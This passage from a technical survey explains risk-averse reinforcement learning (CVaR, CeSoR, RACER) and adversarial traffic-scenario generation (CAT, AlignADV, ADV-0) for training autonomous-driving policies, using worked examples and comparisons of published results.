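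To stop the policy from treating hard brakes as common, CeSoR weights each drive by its probability with the original leader divided by its probability with the harder one. Suppose the sampler raises the chance of a hard brake from 0.2% to 2% per choice and slightly lowers the chances of the other moves. A third of drives now contain at least one hard brake. A drive with exactly one gets a weight of about 0.14, and a drive with none about 1.44, which restores the original proportions. Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. In this example, a drive with two hard brakes gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.014, so training would be somewhat more cautious than a 1% level requires.

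The sampler is a weaker adversary than the learned ones in the earlier experiments. It doesn't observe the follower, and its five probabilities apply to the whole drive, so it can't time a hard brake to come just after the follower speeds up.

These are the test returns in the maze:

| Method | Mean | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR method (GCVaR) | −32 | −32 |
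| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR lowers the mean score by two points and raises the tail score by 56. In the Driving Game, it reduced the CVaR cost, the average loss in the worst 1% of drives, by 28% compared with the other two methods. GCVaR failed to learn reasonable driving and did worse than ordinary policy gradient even on the worst 1%. The car trained with CeSoR kept a longer distance than the one trained with ordinary policy gradient, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the other car's rare collisions. Versions of CeSoR with only one of its two changes scored lower on both the mean and the CVaR.

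The 28% isn't a reduction in crashes, because the score also covers lane-keeping, smoothness and closeness to the leader. The test leader also used the same probabilities as the original training leader. Greenberg and colleagues show how returns vary between test drives but not between training runs, apart from one repetition with slightly different returns. (They call the leader's behaviour "epistemic" uncertainty, but in the usual sense it is aleatoric, since more data wouldn't make the leader predictable.)

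### Risk aversion as protection against a wrong model

CeSoR's sampler makes bad drives more frequent to speed up learning. The same idea explains why a policy trained on CVaR tolerates some errors in its simulator. Imagine an adversary that can't touch the car or the road but can change how often each possible drive happens. It may make any drive up to 1/α times as likely, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. It looks for

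lowest average = min over w of Σ p·w·R, where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and Σ p·w = 1

Here p is the original probability of a drive, R its return and w the factor by which the adversary multiplies its probability. The adversary does most damage by giving the worst drive the full factor 1/α, then the second worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. At that point it has used drives with an original probability of exactly α, because α × 1/α = 1. All other drives get a factor of zero. What remains is the plain average over the worst fraction α, which is CVaR. (If a drive straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.)

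Policy A from the opening section scores +10 on 999 drives out of 1,000 and crashes on the other, scoring −1,000. At α = 1%, the adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 100, so it can raise the crash probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The other nine tenths are ordinary drives, so the average becomes 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91, which is the CVaR calculated in the opening section. Policy B's average is still 8, because it scores 8 on every drive.

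*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this to an adversary that acts during the drive, multiplying the probability of each next event by a factor. The product of these factors along any one drive must not exceed 1/α. A policy that is optimal for CVaR is then also optimal against the worst modelling error within that limit.

Limiting the adversary to one budget for the whole drive makes a large difference. In the Driving Game, about 0.07% of drives contain two or more hard brakes. An adversary with a total factor of 100 can raise that to about 7%. An adversary that could multiply the chance of a hard brake by 100 at every choice, from 0.2% to 20%, would raise it to 93%. A policy trained against this second adversary would hardly follow the leader at all. Chow and colleagues make the same point about earlier robust methods, which allow the worst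 to happen at every step.

An exact optimiser has to keep track of how much of the budget remains. Suppose the worst 1% of drives all include a hard brake by the car ahead. Before the drive, the policy should guard against the worst 1% of outcomes. Once the car ahead has braked hard, which happens in 3.9% of drives, that original 1% makes up about the worst 25% of what can still follow, so the policy should then plan for the worst 25%. Chow and colleagues add the current risk level to the state and compute the optimal policy with a bound on the error. They demonstrated this on a grid with thousands of positions, which is far smaller than the state space of a car with cameras.

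Pinto and colleagues could only loosely compare their adversary's force limit with α. Here the adversary's limit corresponds exactly to α, but this adversary can only change how often events happen.

### Events that never occur in training

The adversary can only multiply the probabilities of drives, so a drive with zero probability in the simulator never occurs in training. If the simulated leader never reverses, no value of α prepares the follower for a leader that does. The same applies to errors in the physics. If the simulator always uses a 1,500-kilogram car on dry asphalt, the adversary cannot make drives with luggage or ice more likely. In a fully deterministic simulator with a single starting position, CVaR equals the mean, and risk aversion adds no protection. The engineer has to put the variation in first, for example by drawing the car's mass and the road's friction at random.

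An event can also be possible but missing from the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares two planners on a small driving example, in which a short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. Both planners optimise CVaR from a fixed set of recorded data, but one uses the single most likely crash probability for each cell, while the other considers a set of plausible probabilities. The first planner is unsafe as long as the data contain few observations of the hazard, while the second stays safe throughout.

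This is unsurprising. If each of the three cells causes a crash 10% of the time and is observed five times, there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 observations includes a crash. The estimated crash probability is then zero, so the tail of the estimated distribution contains no crashes to avoid.

Being more pessimistic about the model closes part of this gap. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) optimizes CVaR under the worst model in a given set, and shows that this reduces to an ordinary risk-sensitive problem when the set allows a fixed amount of model error. For example, if the probability of any drive may be wrong by a factor of up to five, optimizing for the worst 5% of drives under every such model is the same as optimizing for the worst 1% under the original one. The policy becomes more cautious, but only about events that have some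 probability under the original model.

In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) instead apply the risk measure to a range of possible models of the dynamics. They prove that this is equivalent to a particular robust problem. The method needs only one training environment and no adversary. In simulated control tasks, their policies stayed safer when the test conditions changed. This approach can cover a heavier car if the range of models includes heavier cars.

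### A small car that learned outdoors

Training on a real car avoids simulator errors, but crashes during training damage the car. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale remote-controlled car directly on an outdoor figure-eight course about 17 metres long. The policy receives the car's speed, its motion-sensor readings and GPS-based directions to the next two checkpoints. It sets the steering and a target speed. The reward is the car's speed towards the next checkpoint, so a good policy drives close to the speed at which the car would slide or roll over.

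The method uses *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which the network that evaluates actions (the *critic*) predicts the probability of each possible return. Suppose an action earns 1 point now, and the next state has a 90% chance of leading to a return of 10 and a 10% chance of leading to a crash with a return of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic should learn a 90% chance of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and a 10% chance of 1. An ordinary critic would learn only the average, 9.1.

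RACER's critic divides the range of returns into bins. If the bins are at 0, 5 and 10, a return of 1 falls between the first two, so the algorithm assigns four fifths of that return's probability to the bin at 0 and one fifth to the bin at 5, which leaves the average unchanged. It then trains the critic to predict the resulting probabilities and the policy to choose actions with a high CVaR.

Some earlier methods assumed that returns follow a bell curve, which makes CVaR easy to calculate but fits crashes badly. For policy A, a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives an average return of about −100 for the worst 0.1% of drives, but the actual average is −1,000.

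The policy has to use CVaR during training as well as afterwards. A critic's predictions assume that the car will keep following the policy used in training, so they are wrong if the car chooses actions by CVaR only at test time. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, using CVaR only at test time gave a return of −39 in the worst 5% of episodes, while using it in training too gave −32, the same as GCVaR. Distributional methods can therefore also have blindness to success. RACER may be less prone to it because its reward is speed, so many drives are less likely to share exactly the same low return.

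RACER recalculates the CVaR of the remaining drive at every step, using a fixed risk level. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the optimal policy would also depend on the rewards received so far, but a fixed level lets them reuse old data efficiently, which matters because real driving data is slow to collect.

### Pooling the critics' predictions

Early in training, most of the danger comes from having too little data to predict what an action will lead to. RACER trains several critics separately and pools their predictions into one distribution before taking the CVaR. Suppose three critics predict a return of 10 with certainty, and a fourth predicts a 50% chance of a rollover, with a return of 0 if the car rolls and 10 otherwise. The pooled distribution has a 12.5% chance of a rollover, so the average over its worst 10% is 0, although its mean is 8.75. The Berkeley penalty, 0.1 times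 the variance of the four means, would lower the value only to about 8.3.

Stachowicz and Levine proved that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs (7.5 in this example). In one of their simulated rollovers, much as here, only one critic predicted the rollover, and the CVaR dropped immediately while the mean stayed high. The method still fails if no critic predicts the rollover.

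To reduce that risk, they also train the critics to give wide distributions for speeds the car hasn't tried and narrow ones for speeds it has. A wider distribution has a worse tail, so its CVaR falls even if its mean doesn't change.

A third component limits the speed. Training starts with a low maximum, so the first crashes happen at low speed and do little damage. The algorithm raises the maximum only where the critics predict that going faster would improve the CVaR. The algorithm applies the limit through a smooth curve, so a small change in the limit hardly affects actions that were already allowed. For example, with a permitted range of 0 to 2 metres per second, a command of 1.5 becomes 1.46 and a command of 4 becomes 1.995.

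### Speeds and crash counts

On the real car, Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm that their earlier racing system FastRLAP also builds on:

| | SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and other failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 metres per second | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

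RACER ended up 14% faster with half as many failures. The paper's introduction claims a reduction of more than half, which the real-car results don't quite support. There were also only six crashes in total, too few to show much. If both methods were equally likely to crash, a split at least this favourable to RACER would still occur about a third of the time.

The simulated results are much stronger. They are averages over five training runs of 250,000 steps each, on flat and on bumpy ground, and a failure is a rollover:

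| Method | Rollovers, flat | Speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy | Speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| Separate network that rejects unsafe actions | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| Earlier CVaR method with a bell curve | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
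| RACER without adaptive speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER had 72 to 76% fewer rollovers than SAC and was faster. About three quarters of that reduction remained without the special treatment of ignorance. Removing the adaptive limits increased rollovers by about half and barely changed the final speed. The network that rejects unsafe actions was at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn from earlier unsafe driving, and this test provided none.

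Surprisingly, cars trained with a cautious goal drove faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare crashes distort an ordinary critic's estimates, and that a policy which crashes less leaves its critic more capacity for learning to drive fast. In their test of different risk levels, training for the worst 10% of outcomes gave faster driving and far fewer rollovers than maximising the mean with the same method, which supports a benefit from risk aversion itself. Speed dropped sharply when they trained for the worst 5% or less.

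These counts cover all of training, including the early period when the policy drives badly, so they don't show how often the finished policy crashes. Stachowicz and Levine say they aimed to reduce failures enough to obtain a good policy, and that a full-scale car would need a true safety constraint. RACER also requires a set of actions known to be safe from the start. Driving slowly meets that requirement on an empty course, but it may not on a motorway or in the middle of a junction.

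### A claim about the reality gap

RACER trained on the vehicle it was meant for, so its policy didn't have to transfer from a simulator to the real world. Four years earlier, *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) had proposed risk-averse distributional learning as a way to bridge the gap between simulator and reality. Its critic produces 51 sample returns for each action, and the policy learns to raise the average of the lower ones.

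The tests used three simulated walking bodies, with no vehicle or physical robot. Random noise added to the forces at the joints imitated imperfect motors. Each setting had five training runs. For each body and noise level, at least one risk-averse policy did better than the risk-neutral one.

The best policies were only mildly risk-averse. The best setting averaged the worst 90% of predicted returns on one body and the worst half on another, rather than the worst few percent. Ignoring the highest predicted returns may help mainly by correcting a critic that overestimates returns, which would also explain why the risk-averse policy on the second body did better even without noise.

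Independent noise is also an easier problem than the reality gap it stands in for, because it largely cancels out, unlike the errors from a heavier car or a slow steering motor. The experiment shows that mild risk aversion can help against noisy actions, but not whether it helps a policy move from a simulator to a real machine.

### CVaR in driving systems in 2026

Junctions without traffic lights are a natural place to test the two kinds of caution together, because much of the risk comes from other drivers' choices. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, train an ensemble of distributional critics and a policy that maximises the average of their CVaRs. In the example of the four critics, that average is 7.5, so the lone warning has much less influence on the policy than it would in RACER. A separate safety filter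 handles the disagreement between critics by correcting the policy's action before the car carries it out.

The filter limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. If the limit is 10% per step and the car has 20 metres to spare beyond the minimum distance, the next step may use at most 2 metres. Li and colleagues loosen the filter when the critics are less uncertain, so the car doesn't brake needlessly when its policy is reliable. Hoel and colleagues' truck, by comparison, switched to a backup policy at a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues report a better balance of safety and efficiency than other safe-learning methods, including in unusual situations, but only in simulation.

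Other systems use CVaR to choose between plans while driving. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, start with an existing camera-based system that proposes 64 paths for the car. Their addition predicts how each path would turn out in four different futures and estimates ten quantiles of the result. It then ranks the paths by

score = mean − a × (mean − CVaR) − b × spread between the four futures

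where a and b are constants and CVaR is the average of the lowest two quantiles. With the rest of the system unchanged, the score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, rose from 93.1 to 94.2, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. On the harder second version it rose from 48.3 to 51.3, and on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, from 35.7 to 39.5. Four futures are very few for finding rare dangers, though. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 drives will usually be missing from all four unless the network has learned to include it on purpose.

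A planner can also use CVaR as a safety condition. The simplest condition is that the car keeps a minimum distance with a probability of at least 95%, but this ignores how far short the car falls in the other 5%. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) instead penalises the average shortfall in the worst futures. Suppose the car comes too close in four of 100 predicted futures, three times by 10 centimetres and once by 3 metres. This satisfies the simple condition, but the average shortfall over the worst five futures is 66 centimetres, so the penalty still favours a safer path.

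Both versions depend on the predicted futures being representative. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) adds a margin in case they aren't. If ε is the fraction of worst cases and σ the allowance for error in the predictions, the average clearance in those cases must be at least σ/ε. With ε = 5% and σ = 2 centimetres, the car needs an extra 40 centimetres, even if it keeps the minimum distance in every predicted future. The margin protects against an obstacle that moves somewhat differently from the predictions, but not against one the predictions leave out.

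## Adversarial traffic made from recorded driving

Risk-averse training can't prepare a policy for events the simulator never produces. An adversary can add such events, but the Berkeley and Stanford adversaries only interfered with the protagonist's own controls. Later researchers let the adversary drive another car.

### A lead car with limits

In *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021), the adversary drives the car in front of the protagonist on a motorway and receives more reward the closer the protagonist gets. It must keep its speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between −6 and +2 metres per second squared, so that a good follower can avoid every crash.

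A rough calculation supports this. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart (the two-second gap that the protagonist aims for), and the leader brakes as hard as it is allowed to until it slows to 12 metres per second. On the most slippery road in training, the follower can slow down at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. If it brakes at once, the gap shrinks by about 14 metres before the speeds match. So if the cars crash, the follower was already too close or braked too late.

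The protagonist started as a network that imitated a simulated expert driver. When Kuutti and colleagues trained new adversaries against it, it crashed in an average of 800 out of 2,500 drives. After further training against 25 adversaries in parallel, it crashed in 78.

A protagonist could become over-cautious even when the crashes in training were avoidable. One that trained against a single adversary with frozen behaviour never crashed in this test, but it stayed an average of 21 seconds, or nearly 600 metres, behind the car in front. The version with 25 adversaries kept the normal two seconds because its training also penalised actions that differed from those of the original network. But combining that penalty with the single frozen adversary produced a policy that crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 drives against new adversaries.

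### How CAT turns a recording into an attack

Limits on speed and braking are enough when the adversary can only drive straight ahead. At a junction, it can also turn, cut in or cross the protagonist's path in many ways that no human driver would choose. *CAT*, short for closed-loop adversarial training (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), took the adversary's choices from a model of human driving. (This is a different Zhang from the one who analysed alternating training in linear systems.)

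The experiments with CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) used 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings, replayed in the MetaDrive simulator. Each scene lasts nine seconds. CAT leaves the first second as recorded, then gives a new path for the remaining eight seconds to one opponent, a car that the dataset marks as interacting with the ego vehicle.

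A network trained to predict traffic looks at the first second and proposes 32 paths for the opponent, each with a probability. CAT compares every path with the ego vehicle's five most recent drives through the same scene:

score of a path = P(path) × sum over recent drives of P(drive) × 0.99ᵏ

Here k is the time step at which the outlines of the two cars first overlap. A drive without an overlap adds nothing to the score. The factor 0.99ᵏ gives less weight to late collisions, because predictions become less reliable further ahead. CAT picks the path with the highest score, and the policy trains on the altered scene.

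Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight on, its five recent drives are equally likely, and the opponent has two candidate paths:

| Opponent's path | Probability | Recent drives it hits | Time step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts slowly towards the ego vehicle's lane | 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 40 | 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.040 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.08 | 5 of 5 | 20 | 0.08 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.065 |

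CAT chooses the sharp cut-in, although a human driver is almost four times as likely to drift as to cut in. The policy then trains on the cut-in and learns to slow down for it. Once only two of the policy's five latest drives would end in a collision with the car cutting in, the cut-in's score falls to 0.026, and CAT switches to the drifting car. The method is called closed-loop because the policy's recent driving affects which traffic it trains on next.

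Multiplying by the probability favours plausible attacks but doesn't rule out implausible ones. If only one of the 32 paths hits the ego vehicle, CAT chooses it, however unlikely it is.

CAT's main practical advantage is speed. An earlier generator, STRIVE, searches for a crash by gradually adjusting the traffic, which takes 153 seconds per scene. CAT takes 3.3 seconds. For 10,000 training drives, STRIVE would need almost 18 days and CAT about nine hours. CAT's attacks were also no less effective. Against a policy that had already learned to drive in these scenes, CAT caused a crash in 69% of them and STRIVE in 66%, compared with 14% in the unaltered recordings.

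### What the policy learned

Zhang and colleagues trained driving policies on 400 of the scenes with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on the other 100. They compared CAT with three alternatives. The first trained on the recordings alone. The second used a hand-written rule that bends the opponent's path across the ego vehicle's route. The third, the open-loop version, generated all its attacks before training, against the recorded human driver's path. For the adversarial test, CAT generated new attacks against each finished policy.

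| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.89% | 72.91% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.61% | 62.42% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
| Open-loop attacks | 17.15% | 68.89% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
| CAT | 13.43% | 72.47% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

CAT cut crashes by 6.5 percentage points in normal traffic and by 15.2 points in adversarial traffic, without a meaningful loss of progress in normal traffic. Its lead over the open-loop version shows the value of updating the attacks as the policy changes. The hand-written attacks prevented nearly as many crashes, but the policy lost about ten points of route completion, a sign of over-caution. (Two entries of 63.48% also have identical error margins in the paper, so one is probably a copying mistake.)

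A crash rate of 13% in normal traffic would be far too high on a real road, but the replay may account for part of it. The recorded cars don't react to the ego vehicle, so if the policy brakes where the human driver kept going, the car behind may hit it. A standard rule-based driver crashed in 34% of the same unaltered recordings.

The reward may also contribute. In MetaDrive's default settings, which CAT follows, the policy earns about 1 point per metre of progress, loses 1 point for hitting another vehicle and loses 10 for leaving the road. If a collision ends the drive, the policy also misses out on the points for the remaining distance. Even so, when the policy must choose between hitting a car and driving onto the verge, this reward favours the collision.

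### Crashes that nobody could avoid

CAT searches for crashes without checking whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such generators often produce unsolvable scenarios, such as a car in the next lane driving straight into the ego vehicle's side. Braking, accelerating and swerving then all end in the same collision, so the policy can't learn which is best.

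A policy trained on crashes it cannot avoid may learn to make worse decisions before them. Suppose crossing a junction earns 50 points, waiting until the scene ends earns 20, and an unavoidable crash halfway across earns 10. If the adversary causes that crash in 80% of training drives, crossing earns an average of 18 points and the policy learns to wait. In traffic where the crash happens once in a thousand drives, crossing would earn an average of almost 50.

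### Training the generator to leave a way out

Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, uses one rule-based expert driver to judge whether a scenario is solvable, because checking every possible policy is impossible. The expert drives through the scene once for each of the opponent's 32 candidate paths. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. Without the route requirement, a car that never moved could pass the test in many scenes.

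They then adjust the path generator with *direct preference optimisation*, a method from the training of language models. Each training example pairs a solvable path w with an unsolvable path l from the same scene. The generator minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))])

G is the generator's current probability for a path, G₀ is its probability before the adjustment, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. At the start, G equals G₀ and the loss is 0.693. If the generator doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves that of the unsolvable one, the loss falls to 0.659. When all 32 paths are unsolvable, the generator learns to give higher probability to those on which the expert gets further. Choosing the most dangerous path is still a separate step and works as in CAT.

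The adjustment reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 and raised the share of solvable ones from 96.05% to 99.87%. These figures imply a total of about 15,360, or 32 paths for each of the study's 480 scenes. Only 4% of the candidate paths were unsolvable before the adjustment. Unsolvable paths could still have been a much larger share of the attacks CAT selects, because it picks the path most likely to cause a crash and there was more than one unsolvable path per scene on average. The total also suggests that the count includes scenes the generator was trained on, so the result may be weaker on new scenes.

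The remaining scenarios were about as dangerous as before. The average minimum *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, was 0.58 seconds both before and after the adjustment. The paths were also almost as varied as before.

### Choosing scenes that the policy is likely to fail

AlignADV also changes how often each scene appears in training. A separate network predicts the probability p that the current policy will get through a scene, and the scene's chance of selection is proportional to 1 − p. Three scenes with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would make up 7%, 33% and 60% of the drives. The rule favours the scenes that the policy is most likely to fail, although Mei and colleagues describe it as matching difficulty to the policy's ability.

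This makes solvability more important. A solvable scene is sampled less often as the policy learns to handle it, while an unsolvable scene keeps its maximum weight. If the policy succeeds in 75% of solvable scenes and 4% of the library is unsolvable, unsolvable scenes take up 14% of training drives. If only 0.13% of the library is unsolvable, they take up about half a percent.

The network predicts whether the policy will succeed in a scene without running a simulation. Its inputs are a "behavioural fingerprint", which lists the policy's actions in 149 fixed situations, the policy's intended actions at 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, and estimates of how good those intended actions are. The predictions are right 72.9% of the time, and the fingerprint contributes little, since accuracy without it is 72.8%. Among the tenth of scenes where the network rates failure most likely,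 the policy fails in 88.5%.

The policy first trains on unaltered recordings, and the chance of a new attack gradually rises to 90% by the middle of training.

### The final crash rates

Mei and colleagues trained on 382 scenes and tested on 98, using the same simulator and learning algorithm as CAT. All the rows below the second use the adjusted generator and differ only in how they choose scenes:

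| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice of scenes | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks, fixed difficulty ranking | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Solvable attacks, choice by past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
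| Solvable attacks, choice by predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

Solvable attacks alone reduced the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points compared with CAT, to 14.79%. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 2.6 points for the solvable attacks and 1.3 for CAT). Predicting which scenes the policy would fail in reduced the rate by another 3 points. In adversarial traffic, the two changes reduced crashes by 2.5 and 1.9 points respectively.

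Route completion is better evidence for the argument about over-caution, because an over-cautious policy would crash less but also cover less distance. The policy trained on solvable attacks had a route completion about two points higher than CAT's in both kinds of traffic, and it crashed no more often.

AlignADV also needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT. The largest saving was in normal traffic, where AlignADV took about 564,000 steps to bring the crash rate below 16% and CAT took about 950,000. This threshold favors AlignADV because CAT only just gets below it by the end of training, finishing at 15.95%. In adversarial traffic, where the threshold is 36% and CAT finishes at 35.77%, the saving is 30.9%.

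The step counts also exclude preparation. Having the expert drive every candidate path in the 382 training scenes would alone take 12,224 drives, or nearly a million simulation steps, about as many as a whole training run. These steps take less computation than training steps because no network learns from them at the time, and later runs can reuse the adjusted generator.

### Is one expert enough?

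The expert is a poor stand-in for every possible policy, and using it to judge a scenario can produce errors in both directions. It has access to the exact future positions of all other vehicles. It follows its lane, brakes to a stop when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and speeds up when a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear.

Some solvable scenarios will count as unsolvable because the expert has no rule for swerving. If an oncoming car strays into the expert's lane, the expert stops and waits for the impact, while a human driver might steer around the car. The requirement to complete 85% of the route can also make solvable scenarios count as unsolvable. When a car runs a red light, the right response may be to stop for several seconds, but the expert may then fall short of 85% in an eight-second scene. The generator learns to avoid paths that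 create these scenarios, so the policy gets less practice at swerving and waiting.

In other cases, the expert avoids a collision only because it has information about the future. Suppose a car in the next lane begins to swerve 0.6 seconds before contact. A policy that brakes at 8 metres per second squared when the swerve begins slows by less than 5 metres per second before contact. An expert that starts braking at the same rate two seconds before contact slows by 16. The scenario counts as solvable, but a policy without information about the future could avoid the collision only by driving slowly next to every car, which is the over-caution that AlignADV is meant to prevent.

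Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with a group of more advanced ones, which would recover some of the scenarios that need a swerve. This would help with foresight only if the new experts had no more information than the learning policy. A better test might be to search many combinations of steering and braking from the moment the danger becomes visible. ARC's limits on the lead car avoid the problem because they are based on physics rather than on a particular driver, but they work only for a car travelling straight ahead.

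### An attacker that lowers the driver's score

Some of the same researchers worked on ADV-0, which trains its generator in nearly the opposite direction. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0 as a zero-sum game in which the attacker minimises the policy's whole return. An attack can therefore succeed without a collision, by making the car stall at a junction or leave its route.

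If the traffic predictor gives a path the probability P and the policy would earn the return R against it, the ideal attacker chooses the path with a probability proportional to

P × exp(−R/τ)

Each time the return falls by τ, the path becomes about 2.7 times as likely. The attacker always picks the worst path when τ is very small and leaves the traffic unchanged when τ is very large.

This game is another form of the exponential utility from the opening section. Suppose the policy's return is 10 against 90% of paths and 0 against the other 10%, and τ is 5. The attacker raises the share of bad paths from 10% to 45%, which lowers the average return from 9 to 5.5. The objective then adds 2 points as a penalty on the attacker for departing from normal traffic, so the policy's score is 7.5. The risk-averse score −τ × log(average of exp(−R/τ)), computed under normal traffic with no attacker, is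 also 7.5. As with CVaR, the attacker cannot use paths to which the predictor assigns zero probability.

ADV-0 estimates each return by comparing the candidate path with the policy's recent drives, as CAT does for collisions. It then updates the generator during training with preference pairs like AlignADV's, except that the preferred path is the one on which the current policy gets a lower return, rather than the one an expert survives. ADV-0 penalizes the generator for straying too far from human driving but doesn't test whether scenarios are solvable, so the generator can learn to produce unavoidable crashes as long as they look plausible.

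ADV-0's developers trained policies with six learning algorithms and tested them in several kinds of traffic. These are the average crash rates, where SAGE is another attack generator that none of these policies had trained against:

| Training | Normal | CAT's attacks | ADV-0's attacks | SAGE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 30.7% |
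| ADV-0 with a fixed generator | 16.7% | 29.9% | 31.7% | 27.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

ADV-0 has the lowest crash rate in every column. It also completed more of the route than CAT in normal traffic (74.2% compared with 72.0%), so it didn't avoid crashes by driving less. Against SAGE's attacks, which are the best test of unfamiliar traffic, ADV-0's crash rate was 4.4 points lower than CAT's, and the version with a fixed generator achieved 3.7 points of that reduction. Choosing attacks by return therefore seems to matter more here than retraining the generator. Retraining also lengthens a million-step run from 4.5 hours to 5.9.

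Results were best with τ = 0.1. They were worse with τ close to zero, probably because an attacker that always picks the worst path overwhelms the policy early in training, which is a familiar problem in vehicle control.

The developers also selected especially dangerous scenes from the original recordings, such as those in which two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. In simulations of these scenes, where the other cars reacted to the ego vehicle, the ADV-0 policy had a near miss in 63% of drives, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for a policy trained only on the recordings.

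The paper proves a lower limit on the return in real traffic:

real return ≥ return against the attacker − (γ × √2 / (1 − γ)) × V × √D

V is the highest possible return, and D measures how far the generator has moved from the original traffic predictor. With γ = 0.99, the factor before V is 140. In a long training run, the developers measured a generator drift of 0.27. If that is the D in the formula, the guaranteed return is the return against the attacker minus about 73 times the highest possible return. Any policy that makes progress would do better than that, so the guarantee is uninformative at this distance. It would become informative only for a D below about 0.00005.

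### Comparing the three methods

CAT, AlignADV and ADV-0 all use scenes from the same Waymo dataset in the same simulator, and all three have results for the TD3 algorithm. Mei and colleagues did not test against ADV-0, but both later studies retrained CAT, which provides a common reference:

| Policy | Source of the result | Crashes, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
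| CAT | Zhang and colleagues | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |
| CAT | Mei and colleagues | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| CAT | ADV-0 study | 16.0% | 34.3% | 75.5% |
| AlignADV | Mei and colleagues | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |
| ADV-0 | ADV-0 study | 18.7% | 30.0% | 78.7% |

The two retrained versions of CAT have nearly identical results, so comparing the new methods across these studies is reasonable. In adversarial traffic, AlignADV and ADV-0 both crash about 4 percentage points less often than the retrained CAT. (For the ADV-0 study, the column shows crashes under CAT's attacks.) In normal traffic, AlignADV crashes 4.2 points less often than the retrained CAT, and ADV-0 crashes 2.7 points more often. ADV-0 therefore leads in normal traffic on the six-algorithm average but not with TD3, although the difference with TD3 is within the variation between training runs.

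This pattern is consistent with unavoidable crashes distorting training, since AlignADV filters them out and ADV-0 doesn't. But AlignADV's gain in normal traffic came mostly from its choice of scenes, and ADV-0 has no mechanism for choosing scenes. Adding AlignADV's solvability test to ADV-0 and changing nothing else would separate the two explanations.

Neither new method matches the 28.2% that Zhang and colleagues reported for CAT in adversarial traffic. Their study used a different selection of scenes and may have trained for longer. It lists "10E6" steps, which could mean one million or ten million, while the later studies used one million. A difference of a few points between papers can therefore come from the set-up alone.

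In all three methods, the opponent's path is fixed before the drive begins. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the opponent doesn't brake, hesitate or try again, and it can't exploit a policy that always gives way. The policy therefore learns to avoid cars on fixed paths but doesn't learn to negotiate with a car that responds to it.

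## Self-play without a designated adversary

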